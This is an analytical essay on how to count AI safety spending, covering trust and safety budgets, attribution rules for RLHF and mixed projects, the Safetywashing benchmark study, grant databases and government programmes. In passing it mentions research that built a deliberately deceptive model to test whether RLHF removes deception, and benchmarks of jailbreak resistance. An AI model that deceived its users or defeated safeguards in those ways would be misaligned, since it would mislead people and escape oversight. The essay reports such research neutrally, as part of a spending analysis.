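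People also attach these sums to whichever harm they are discussing. In April 2026, Meta gave the Philippine government a similar figure in a letter about false and misleading posts. The Global Filipino Magazine ran the headline *Meta tells Philippine gov’t it has 40,000 people and $30B fighting misinformation*, although Meta had given the money and staff for safety and security as a whole. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* reports that the company has invested more than $8 billion in privacy since 2019. Adding that to the safety and security total could count some spending twice, because Meta doesn't explain whether the two totals overlap.

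TikTok told the Bangkok Post that it spends $2 billion a year on trust and safety (Leesa-nguansuk 2025, *TikTok touts $2bn of online safety and trust measures*). The UK government's *Technology and Trust and Safety* gives a range of $100 million to $5 billion for large digital companies and $1 million to $5 million for most small and medium ones. Meta's figure matches the $5 billion upper limit and may be the source of it.

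Companies have reasons to make these numbers look large. Facebook published its $13 billion total a week after the Wall Street Journal used leaked documents to show that the company often failed to fix serious problems its own researchers had found. The figures could be accurate, but companies don't need an outside auditor to approve their definition of "safety and security".

Spending could also fall without protection falling with it. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes layoffs of trust and safety staff at Meta, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram* that Meta plans to rely less on outside moderators and more on large language models. If a model can check posts for less than contractors can, the budget may shrink while the platform removes as much abuse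 as before. If the model makes more mistakes, users will be worse off, and we can't tell from the spending total which of these happened.

### AI security and assurance firms

AI security firms sell other companies tools that block attacks on chatbots or monitor AI agents, and assurance firms test, audit or certify AI systems. Investment in these firms is not the same as safety spending. An investor who buys shares is paying for a claim on future profits, and the firm may spend the money over several years, partly on advertising and sales. If the investor buys the shares from an earlier shareholder, the firm receives nothing.

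Suppose a start-up raises $60 million, spends $20 million in its first year and sells $15 million of subscriptions. Counting the $60 million would greatly overstate that year's work, because the start-up still has $55 million in the bank at the end of the year. The $15 million may also appear in the customers' security budgets, so a total should include either the start-up's spending or the customers' payments, but not both.

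A platform's moderation budget and its contractor's revenue can include the same money, and this overlap is likely to be common. In the UK government report, 58 percent of small digital companies worked with outside providers to develop trust and safety tools, while 83 percent of large platforms preferred to build their own. Companies outsourced content moderation more than any other service.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to help review the incident, and two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Any fee CrowdStrike charged would count as OpenAI's security spending. If charities funded some of the non-profits' work, that money would count towards a total of grants.

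### Policy work, advocacy and training

Policy funding pays people to study possible rules, draft them and persuade officials to adopt them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count this work, but ETO usually wouldn't. The best argument for including it is that one law can change what every company does, which no single company's safety team can do.

A count of AI safety spending shouldn't include all policy work on AI. The Center for Data Innovation's study of the AI Act, for example, was policy work that aimed to show the law would cost too much. Money spent arguing against safety rules shouldn't automatically count as safety spending, though the researchers may be right, and a badly designed law could itself do harm. Whoever makes the count has to judge each project's purpose, which will often mean judging its politics too.

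Some advocacy would add very little to a spending total, even if it had a large effect. AI companies signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged governments to help build tools for slowing automated AI development. Writing and signing a letter takes a few days of staff time, but if governments acted on it, it could have a larger effect than many expensive research programmes.

Training programmes pay for courses, supervisors and living costs for people who want to work on AI safety. Under the main-purpose rule they count in full, because their aim is to produce safety researchers. Some trainees will later take jobs making AI systems more capable, and others may not contribute for years. Someone measuring safety work done this year might therefore leave training out, while someone measuring all the money devoted to the problem would include it.

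### Adding the layers together

The table adds the activities one at a time. "No figure" means that none of the sources cited here gives a dollar amount for that activity. The figures come from different years, so the totals show how the choice of activities affects spending and aren't estimates for any single year.

Of the spending that companies have reported, trust and safety makes by far the largest difference to the total. Adding the $7 billion from Meta and TikTok alone raises the total to 140 times the top of Ord's range, or 700 times the bottom. Most of that $7 billion probably has little to do with harm from AI, but counting even 1 percent of it would add $70 million, more than the top of Ord's range.

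| Activity added | Yearly figure | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | $10 million to $50 million worldwide (Ord, 2020, for all work on AI risk) | $10 million to $50 million |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | **No figure** | The same, plus an unknown amount |
| Protection of weights and company systems | **No figure** | The same, plus an unknown amount |
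| Monitoring of running models | **No figure** in dollars; about 20 percent of monitored inference computing at OpenAI (2026) | The same, plus an unknown amount |
| Legal compliance | **No figure** for money actually spent; critics forecast €10.9 billion a year in Europe by 2025 | $10 million to $50 million, or about €11 billion with the forecast |
| Trust and safety | $7 billion at two companies: Meta ($5 billion, 2023) and TikTok ($2 billion, 2025) | About $7 billion, or $7 billion plus €10.9 billion with the forecast |
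| Policy work, advocacy and training | **No figure** of its own; Ord's range may include some of it | The same, plus an unknown amount |

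## Work that makes AI both safer and more capable

Alignment research and some security work serve a company's business as well as safety, so anyone counting safety spending has to decide how much of this work's cost to include. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### How a safety method became a product method

RLHF starts with a model that has already learned to write by predicting text. A company hires people to compare the model's answers and pick the better ones. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person would like a new answer. They then adjust the original model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

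The effect of the training depends on what the raters prefer. A chatbot becomes less dangerous if they mark it down for explaining how to poison someone, and a better product if they reward it for writing code that works.

RLHF began as alignment research. By 2023, Vox described it as a very common way to train language models and as one of the standard techniques for improving AI and making it safer. The article follows researchers at the AI company Anthropic who were using this by then ordinary tool to study a safety problem. They were building a model that deceives its users, to find out whether standard RLHF would remove the deception.

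There is a stronger case for counting money spent on inventing RLHF as safety spending than money spent on applying it to this year's chatbot. Stephen McAleese, who counts RLHF as a safety contribution in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, avoids this problem by estimating the cost of companies' safety teams. This is practical, but it makes the total depend on how companies assign staff to teams. If an engineer moves from the safety team to a product team and keeps running the same training, her salary is no longer counted.

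### Safetywashing: an attempt to measure the difference

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace arguments about purpose with a measurement. The group, led by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, asked whether models do better on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, simply because they are more capable. They use "safetywashing" to mean passing off gains in general capability as gains in safety.

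They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of general ability, including school maths and medical questions. They rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that best separates the models. Each model's capability score was its value on that combination, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results.

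Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

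The table gives some of the results for chat models. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
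| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer in a conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another chatbot | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
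| WMDP, cybersecurity part | Lacking knowledge that could help an attacker | −0.86 |

In the study by Ren and colleagues, about half of the benchmarks closely tracked general capability, but a benchmark's name was a poor guide to whether it did. For example, two measures of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had correlations with accuracy of 0.20 and more than 0.95.

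The higher figure came from the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is 60 percent sure of every answer and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A model that is 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time is also perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The Brier score therefore makes the more accurate model look better calibrated than the other.

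On this evidence, RLHF that teaches a chatbot to please its users is mostly capability work, because MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena both track capability. RLHF that teaches the chatbot to resist jailbreaks is more plausibly safety work. Since both use the same method, listing "RLHF" as a safety technique doesn't settle which RLHF work to count as safety spending.

Ren and colleagues proposed that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability, and that companies should claim a safety improvement only if safety has improved more than general progress would explain. They blamed safetywashing partly on public relations and partly on a habit of treating anything from a safety team as safety research. Researchers also have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants, which makes any spending count based on the aims in grant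 descriptions less reliable.

Some of the same researchers summarised the work in a post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, and readers raised several objections. One pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so the safety work itself might explain a correlation. If companies started removing knowledge about weapons from every new model, scores on the weapons benchmarks would begin to rise with capability too. The reader added that someone could lower a correlation by choosing models with many safeguards. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on which models are chosen and don't show causation, but defended them as a starting point.

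Another reader asked why the paper relied on correlation when the slope matters more. If the weakest model scores 90 on a benchmark and the strongest scores 91, the correlation could be perfect, but the difference would be too small to advertise as a breakthrough. The researcher accepted much of this and wrote that the paper could have been more explicit.

Using the test to sort spending creates another problem. The post recommends looking for training methods that tie safety to capability, so that safety improves as models grow. RLHF may have done some of this. TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.70 with capability in base models, which haven't had chat training, and 0.81 in chat models. If a safety method worked this way, its benchmark would look like a capability benchmark, and later spending on the method would no longer count as safety spending because the method had succeeded.

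The correlations are also old. They come from open models available by mid-2024 and, according to the post, would change as models improved. Even current correlations would describe benchmarks, and most projects don't aim at a single benchmark. The study is more useful for checking claims about safety than for dividing a budget.

### Four rules for a $100 million project

Dividing a budget between safety and capability requires an explicit rule. Suppose a company spends $100 million on RLHF for a new chatbot. Its raters spend 80 percent of their time judging whether answers are useful and 20 percent judging whether they are dangerous. Training the chatbot for usefulness alone would have cost $85 million, because the company would still have needed most of the same software and computing.

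In the formulas below, C is the project's full cost, s is the attribution share, n is the number of purposes, and B is what the company would have spent anyway.

| Rule | Safety spending | Result for this project |
|---|---|---|
| Main-purpose rule | C if preventing harm is the main aim, otherwise 0 | $0 |
| Fixed attribution share | s × C | $20 million, with s = 0.2 |
| Equal split | C ÷ n | $50 million, with n = 2 |
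| Extra cost only | C − B | $15 million |

The main-purpose rule needs the least information, but the total can depend on a single judgment. If the company persuaded the person counting that the project was mainly about safety, the total would rise from zero to $100 million, twice the top of Ord's range for the whole world. The total also depends on what counts as one project. Someone who treated the danger ratings as a separate $20 million project would count only that part.

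Counting a fixed share avoids this jump, and governments do something similar when they count part of a mixed aid project as climate spending. But the total depends on how the share is measured. The 20 percent here is based on the raters' time. If the danger ratings used only 5 percent of the computing, a share based on computing would give $5 million. An analyst who picks the basis after seeing the results can choose the one that gives the total they prefer.

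Outsiders can apply an equal split without seeing the company's accounts, because it requires only a list of purposes. It is also the easiest rule to abuse, since a project that spends 1% of its budget on safety would still have half its cost counted as safety spending. People can also disagree about the list. If the company also wanted the chatbot to be cheaper to run, there would be three purposes, and $33 million would count as safety spending.

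Extra cost is the best measure of how much more a company spends because of a danger. It works well for additions such as OpenAI's monitoring, which uses its own computing power. But for RLHF, it requires estimating what the company would have done without the safety aim, and only the company has much of the evidence for that.

Some costs also serve both aims. Suppose a $100 million project would have cost $40 million if it had only reduced danger, so adding usefulness cost an extra $60 million. Suppose also that adding safety cost an extra $15 million. These extra costs total $75 million, and the other $25 million pays for things that both aims need. Counting half of that $25 million as safety spending would raise the safety figure from $15 million to $27.5 million.

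The extra cost can also shrink while the work stays the same. Once customers expect a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, the company would pay for the danger ratings even if it cared only about sales. Its extra cost for safety would then fall from $15 million to zero, although the chatbot would be as safe as before.

### How official statistics handle mixed purposes

Government statisticians have faced the same problem for decades when measuring environmental spending. Eurostat's *Environmental protection expenditure accounts* (2017), a handbook from the European Union's statistical office, limits the accounts to activities whose main purpose is to prevent, reduce or eliminate pollution or other damage to the environment, including repairing damage afterwards. A filter on a factory chimney is easy to classify because it has little other use. A new furnace that pollutes less and also burns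 less fuel is harder, since its main purpose may be to save money.

The criterion hasn't removed the need for shares. Eurostat's *Environmental expenditure statistics* (2007), an earlier handbook on public spending, includes tables of the environmental share of particular budget items and subsidies. Company surveys come close to the extra-cost rule, because when a firm buys new equipment with an environmental component, the respondent has to estimate how much that component adds to the equipment's value. A count of AI safety spending could do the same, using the main-purpose rule for separate projects and an explicit share or extra cost for mixed ones.

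Statisticians use other criteria to decide which work counts as research. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* requires research and development to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome and systematic, and to produce results that others can transfer or reproduce. The first experiments with RLHF would have met all five criteria. A team that repeats an established recipe on a new model, with a predictable result, would probably not meet the novelty and uncertainty criteria.

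Product development and research are therefore different, even when the same people do both. *Defining Experimental Development* (2019), a guidance text, describes product development as the whole process from the first idea to the market. Experimental development is the part of that process that generates new knowledge, and it ends when the work no longer meets the research criteria.

Suppose the company with the $100 million project spends $10 million testing a new way to collect ratings and $90 million on established methods. Only the $10 million is research under the Frascati criteria. Those criteria don't depend on whether the research makes anyone safer, so a count of safety research also needs the main-purpose rule. The count would include the $10 million if the company developed the new method mainly to prevent harm, but not if it mainly wanted cheaper ratings. A wide count could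 still include whatever share of the $90 million the rule allows, as spending on routine operations that reduce harm.

### A company with one product

The same question applies to a whole company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, cofounded it in June 2024 to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) puts its total funding at $8 billion, a figure credited to The Economist. About $5 billion of that came from the chip maker Nvidia.

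The total is uncertain. Nvidia did not disclose the size of its investment, and Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* attributes the $5 billion figure to Bloomberg. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* mentions about $2 billion from earlier investors, which would make the total $7 billion. Either total is what SSI has raised since 2024, and its yearly spending could be much lower. If it spent the $8 billion evenly over four years, it would spend $2 billion a year.

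On its website, Safe Superintelligence describes its purpose as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company treats safety and capabilities "in tandem", and plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure safety stays ahead. This sounds partly like a safety project and partly like any other company trying to build the most powerful AI it can.

Under the main-purpose rule, either all of SSI's $2 billion a year counts as safety spending or none of it does. The argument for counting it is that SSI's founders set out to build superintelligence safely, and perhaps expect someone else to build it carelessly if they don't. The argument against is that SSI's product is superintelligence, and safety is a quality that product should have. An aircraft maker wants its planes to be safe, but its whole budget wouldn't count as spending on air safety.

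A figure of zero is more convincing for SSI as a whole, because its immediate plans for the money concern scale. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, quotes the company as saying that the investment will let it increase its computing tenfold in 12 months, because its research is now "worth scaling". Some of that research may well be on alignment, and a count could include that part as a separate project if SSI published its cost.

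The argument for counting the $2 billion would also apply far beyond SSI. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, similarly told Vox that a lack of experiments on the most advanced models was holding safety research back, and Anthropic concluded that it might need to build such models itself. If building a powerful system counts as safety spending whenever the builder hopes to make it safe, then so does much of the money spent on making AI more capable, and Ord's contrast between safety spending and capabilities spending would mean very little.

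A fixed share of 20 percent gives $400 million a year, eight times the top of Ord's range, but no published breakdown supports 20 percent or any other share. An equal split gives $1 billion, but approaching two aims "in tandem" doesn't mean spending the same amount on each. NVIDIA (2026) announced that the companies would also work together on improving its computing platforms. Counting that as a third purpose with an equal share would cut safety's part to about $667 million.

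The amount counted under the extra-cost rule depends on what would have happened without the safety aim. If investors would have given Sutskever the same money to build a superintelligence with no special attention to safety, the extra cost is only what SSI spends on precautions that such a company would skip. If he would never have started the company without that aim, the extra cost could be the full $2 billion. Nobody outside SSI can say with much confidence which would have happened, and the founders might not know either.

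A published total should therefore list SSI on a separate line, with the rule beside it. Adding $2 billion to the top of Ord's range would make that figure 41 times as large, and readers who disagreed about the company's purpose would need to be able to subtract the $2 billion.

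## Adding up grants and public budgets

Charities publish more about their AI safety spending than companies do, so most totals start from grant records. Someone lists the funders, takes each one's grants for a year, keeps those that fit a definition of AI safety and adds them up. This is harder when grants last several years, when money passes through more than one funder, or when a funder has announced a gift but hasn't paid it.

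### The early totals

The series starts with AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post that first appeared on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog. It estimates spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites the same post for a 2017 total of about $9 million, perhaps from a different version.

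The 2017 author added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly on existential risk from machine superintelligence, estimating the relevant share for those that also did other things. The author also tried to count money in the year the work happens. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, awarded a round of grants in 2015, but the author assumed that recipients spent nothing that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later.

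The 80,000 Hours estimate of about $40 million for 2019 came from a funder's grants database. McAleese also starts from funders, adding up the grants that major funds made for research on risks from advanced AI and recording each one in the year the funder made it. In 2021, Open Philanthropy made a five-year grant of $11 million to CHAI, a university research centre, which adds $11 million to his 2021 total and nothing to the next four years. Under the 2017 method, the same grant would add about $2.2 million to each of the five years if CHAI spent it evenly.

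McAleese is more careful about regranting, where one funder gives money to another to distribute as grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and made about $4.3 million in AI safety grants that year. Counting both funders' grants in full could count up to $3.1 million twice, so he subtracts Open Philanthropy's gifts to the fund from Open Philanthropy's total.

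Some grants are promised but never paid, and others have to be returned. The FTX Future Fund, a charity linked to the cryptocurrency company FTX, started making grants in February 2022 and closed in November, when FTX went bankrupt. Recipients had to return many of the later donations. McAleese therefore counts only grants made before August 2022, about $32 million, and warns that this figure may still be too high if the fund didn't pay all of them. He also leaves out $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021, because the institute is itself a funder and could take many years to spend it.

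### Academic research

Universities also do AI safety research, which McAleese estimates adds between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The range is wide because the lower figure counts only academics connected with effective altruism, while the upper figure also includes other academics whose work contributes to AI safety.

The argument for a high figure is that academia is enormous. Many computer scientists work on making models more robust or easier to understand, and even if only a small fraction of that work helps with advanced AI, the total could be large. McAleese mentions another forum post that uses this reasoning to estimate that academia contributes about as much as effective altruists do.

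He prefers about $1 million a year because he thinks the charities in his total already fund most academic groups that work on AI safety, including CHAI. Counting such a group's full budget as academic spending would count those grants twice. This is a good reason to avoid the top of the range, but it mostly doesn't apply to researchers who have government grants and no connection to effective altruism. Adding $64 million to his 2024 total would increase it by more than half, while adding $220,000 would hardly change it.

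### Two totals for 2024

The web page with McAleese's survey has two totals for 2024. McAleese calculated $111.2 million from grant data when he updated the survey in January 2025. In the comments, a reader estimated $189 million by projecting from earlier figures and including some money that McAleese left out.

| Source of money | Reader's projection for 2024 | McAleese's count for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
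| Open Philanthropy | $80 million | $63.6 million |
| AI companies' own safety work | $30 million | Not included |
| Future of Life Institute | $30 million | $5 million |
| UK government taskforce | $20 million | Not included |
| Jaan Tallinn, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20 million | $13.2 million |
| US National Science Foundation | $5 million | $10 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $2 million | $4 million |
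| OpenAI's grants to outside researchers | Not included | $9.9 million |
| Everything else | $2 million | $5.5 million |
| Total | $189 million | $111.2 million |

The company, taskforce and Future of Life Institute rows account for $75 million of the $78 million gap. The reader assumed that the institute could turn its cryptocurrency into $300 million and spend that over ten years, but doubted that it would spend $30 million in 2024. McAleese used the grant programmes that the institute announced that year.

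Open Philanthropy's own figure changes the total more than either of them did. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, which means bringing new people and organisations into the field. That is 2.6 times McAleese's figure for the funder, and using it in his table would raise the total to about $216 million. Coefficient Giving may have included unpublished grants, or work that McAleese's definition excludes, but the post doesn't give enough detail to tell.

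### The 2026 funder bulletin

Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, keeps a more recent list of 13 funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). As of the 1 November update, its rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Manifund doesn't publish a total, and it describes many of the rows as best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
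|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Forecast by a member of staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate, from an announcement in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target on a web page that Longview later removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Plan to give "up to" this much across several causes |
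| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Recommendations from one grant round |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million | A mixture of reported totals and estimates |

The five largest rows make up 89 percent of the 2026 total, and all five are plans or estimates. The table also slightly overstates growth from 2025 because it has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors and raised and paid out more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

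An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in the summer, shows how quickly these forecasts change. The running total of AI grants on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June. Manifund's staff doubled the $177 million increase to get a full-year estimate of about $350 million, which assumes that donors will give as much in the second half of the year as in the first. By November, Manifund had cut the estimate to $200 million.

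Other forecasts were too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, expected to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, but its main round alone was about $64 million. The figure for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making platform, rose from $20 million to $45 million. The total was about $1.8 billion in both versions because the increases and decreases happened to cancel out.

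### Checking the largest rows

For 2025, Manifund added up two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI with $324.3 million of grants and one for global catastrophic risks with $85 million. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for AI. That figure may leave out some policy work, while the catastrophic risks fund may include grants that have little to do with AI. Manifund points out that the public database lacks a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and that the 2025 figure for the catastrophic risks fund fell by $12 million within two weeks.

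The $1 billion figure for 2026 is better supported. It comes from Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a job advertisement in which he wrote that Coefficient Giving expected to move about that much for AI from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. He expected more from other donors. In September, Coefficient Giving reported that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, not counting its biosecurity grants.

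Total grant commitments differ from annual spending because grants often last for years. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Together, these two grants add about $138 million to total commitments but fund about $58 million of work a year.

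If Coefficient Giving paid half of each year's commitments that year and the other half the next year, its commitments of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and $1 billion for 2026 would result in payments of about $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026. If its giving stopped growing, payments would catch up with commitments within a year. While giving grows this fast, adding up commitments will substantially overstate how much work has been paid for.

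Grants from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, are harder to check. In June 2026, the foundation wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was "working to finalize more than $130 million in grants" for what it calls AI resilience. The summer version of the bulletin treated this as money already given. By November, the foundation still hadn't published a list of the grants. The programme also covers biological threats and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of it would belong in a narrow count of AI safety spending.

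The OpenAI Foundation will invest at least $1 billion over a year in medical research, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). Inside Philanthropy, a news site that Manifund cites, reported in September that the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. Someone could therefore report the foundation's giving as $1 billion, $750 million or $200 million, depending on whether they counted the pledge, approved agreements or payments, but none of these is a figure for AI safety.

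The foundation's row for 2025 is zero. Manifund rightly left out the $40.5 million that the foundation gave to 208 American community organisations that December, because the grants were for strengthening communities and giving more people access to the benefits of AI.

The totals for Longview and Macroscopic also cover causes other than AI safety. Longview advises wealthy donors, and a later job advertisement put its 2025 giving at more than $75 million, including work on other risks such as nuclear war. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that also funds animal welfare, and its $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes combined.

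### One dollar in several rows

Manifund warns that some of its rows overlap but doesn't expect the overall picture to change much. The overlaps that outsiders can identify are small. Based on the first ten months, Manifund estimates that the training organisation BlueDot Impact will make $11 million of grants in 2026, and some of BlueDot's money comes from Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz is supplying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and promised about $5 million to Lightcone Commons, and it is unclear whether the $1 billion from Good Ventures includes either sum. A fund run by the former investment manager JueYan Zhang gave almost $3 million through Manifund's website. Together these come to about $48 million, less than 3 percent of the 2026 total.

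Advisers could create a larger overlap, because the donors they advise might count the same gifts themselves. Longview moves most of its money by recommending grants to donors. If half of its $200 million came from donors with their own rows, the 2026 total would be $100 million too high. Coefficient Giving also directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

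Counting what recipients receive, as the 2017 study did, avoids this problem as long as nobody mixes the two methods. The research non-profit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had received more than $30 million of commitments during 2025. Its supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which all have rows in the bulletin, so adding FAR.AI's $30 million to those rows would count much of it twice.

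A single payment can also be counted under two causes. When Coefficient Giving invests in an AI or biosecurity company, it usually gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work might affect. A count of AI safety funding might include the cash paid to the company while a count of global health funding includes the shares, although Coefficient Giving paid only once.

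Manifund's grants database, Trace, lists individual grants, which might help with some of this. It covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding over more than 20 years when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by November. These are running totals, so neither can be used as a yearly figure. Manifund cautions that AI software assigned most of the cause labels and that some fund totals are its own guesses. For Zhang's fund, only 9 percent of the recorded money appears as individual grants.

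### Government money

Public spending is the weakest part of these totals. McAleese's survey and Manifund's bulletin mention several government programmes, but neither gives a yearly budget for the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the EU AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act. A total that includes only the grants in those sources therefore counts spending on all three as zero.

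| Programme | Announced sum | Period | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Foundation Model Taskforce (2023), forerunner of the AI Security Institute | £100 million | Not stated | No yearly figure |
| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | More than £27 million | Not stated | Companies and charities contributed, with no published breakdown |
| US National Science Foundation safety research | $20 million | 2023 and 2024 | Open Philanthropy paid $5 million |
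| AI Forge, a US programme that involves the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $1.5 million per award | One year | No published total |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, own budget | No figure | | |
| EU AI Office | No figure | | |

The table lists announced sums, which don't show how much a government paid out in a year. The £100 million for the British taskforce is about $127 million at the exchange rate in McAleese's survey. Spread over two years, it would add about $63 million to his 2024 total, an increase of more than half. Over five years, it would add $25 million. The reader who entered $20 million was in effect assuming the money would last more than six years.

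The National Science Foundation programme is easier to count, because both its period and Open Philanthropy's share are public. Taxpayers provided $15 million over two years, or $7.5 million a year. McAleese's table lists the full $10 million for 2024 and has a separate row for Open Philanthropy, so it may count the charity's $2.5 million twice.

Outsiders can't make this correction for the Alignment Project because its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and Zhang's fund, and nobody has published how much each gave. The £27 million can be counted in the government's total, the companies' or the charities', but only once.

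Some public research money is too general to classify. In 2022, the main British research funder, UK Research and Innovation, announced £117 million to train at least 500 doctoral students in AI. The subjects included health, defence and the creative industries as well as "responsible and trustworthy AI". The full £117 million is more than McAleese's combined total for all charities and grant programmes in 2024, but none of it would count under the main-purpose rule.

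The UK AI Security Institute's remit includes fraud, so its full budget belongs in a middle count. A narrow count should include only the part aimed at global catastrophes, and identifying that part would require a breakdown of the institute's spending by project.

### Sorting one fund's grants by cause

Even with a complete list of payments, someone has to decide which ones are for AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million of grants in 2025, and an analyst later used the recipients' websites to label each of the 89 organisations with one or two causes. The minimum for a cause counts only organisations that clearly work mainly on it, while the maximum also counts every organisation that has it as one of two labels.

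| Cause | Minimum | Average | Maximum | Share of all money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2 million | $29.4 million | $30.6 million | 82 to 89 percent |
| Biological risks | $2.3 million | $2.6 million | $2.9 million | 7 to 8 percent |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $30,000 | $161,000 | $292,000 | 0.1 to 0.9 percent |
| Everything else | $1.3 million | $2.1 million | $2.9 million | 4 to 8 percent |

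About $2.5 million went to organisations with two labels. Adding up the minimums leaves this money out, and adding up the maximums counts it twice. Adding up the midpoints counts it once, because each cause gets half of every shared grant, as under the equal-split rule for two purposes.

The choice barely affects AI, since most recipients work on little else. For other catastrophic risks, the maximum is almost ten times the minimum. Within the same fund, the ratio of AI to that category would be about 940 to 1 using the two minimums and 105 to 1 using the two maximums. A few shared grants account for the difference.

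The analyst classified each organisation only by its work from the previous two years, because several recipients had recently moved into AI and their older work might have given them a different label. For 2024, McAleese counted $13.2 million of the fund's $19.86 million as AI safety, or 66 percent, against an average of 86 percent in the 2025 analysis. Some of that rise probably reflects a real change in what the fund supports, but part of it could also come from the two people using different rules. Manifund's row for 2025 includes the fund's full $35 million, about $5.6 million more than the analyst's average for AI.

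Recommendations can also change after publication. The fund announced $64.58 million for its 2026 main round and later reduced this to $63.13 million. It withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, although it had already paid him an earlier grant.

### Quoting an old total as current

The bulletin's rows add up to a 2026 total that is 37 times the top of Ord's range for 2020 and 185 times the bottom. For a comparison field that receives $2 billion a year, replacing Ord's upper figure with the bulletin's total would cut the ratio of that field's spending to AI safety spending from 40 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1. Much of the change is growth in AI safety funding, but some comes from replacing an estimate of spending with a list of commitments and plans.

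A recently updated page can also contain old figures. McAleese updated his chart and added the 2024 table in January 2025, but the survey's text still describes Open Philanthropy's $46 million in 2023 and an estimate of company spending from the same period. Anyone who quotes the text and dates it to the update would be off by a year or more.

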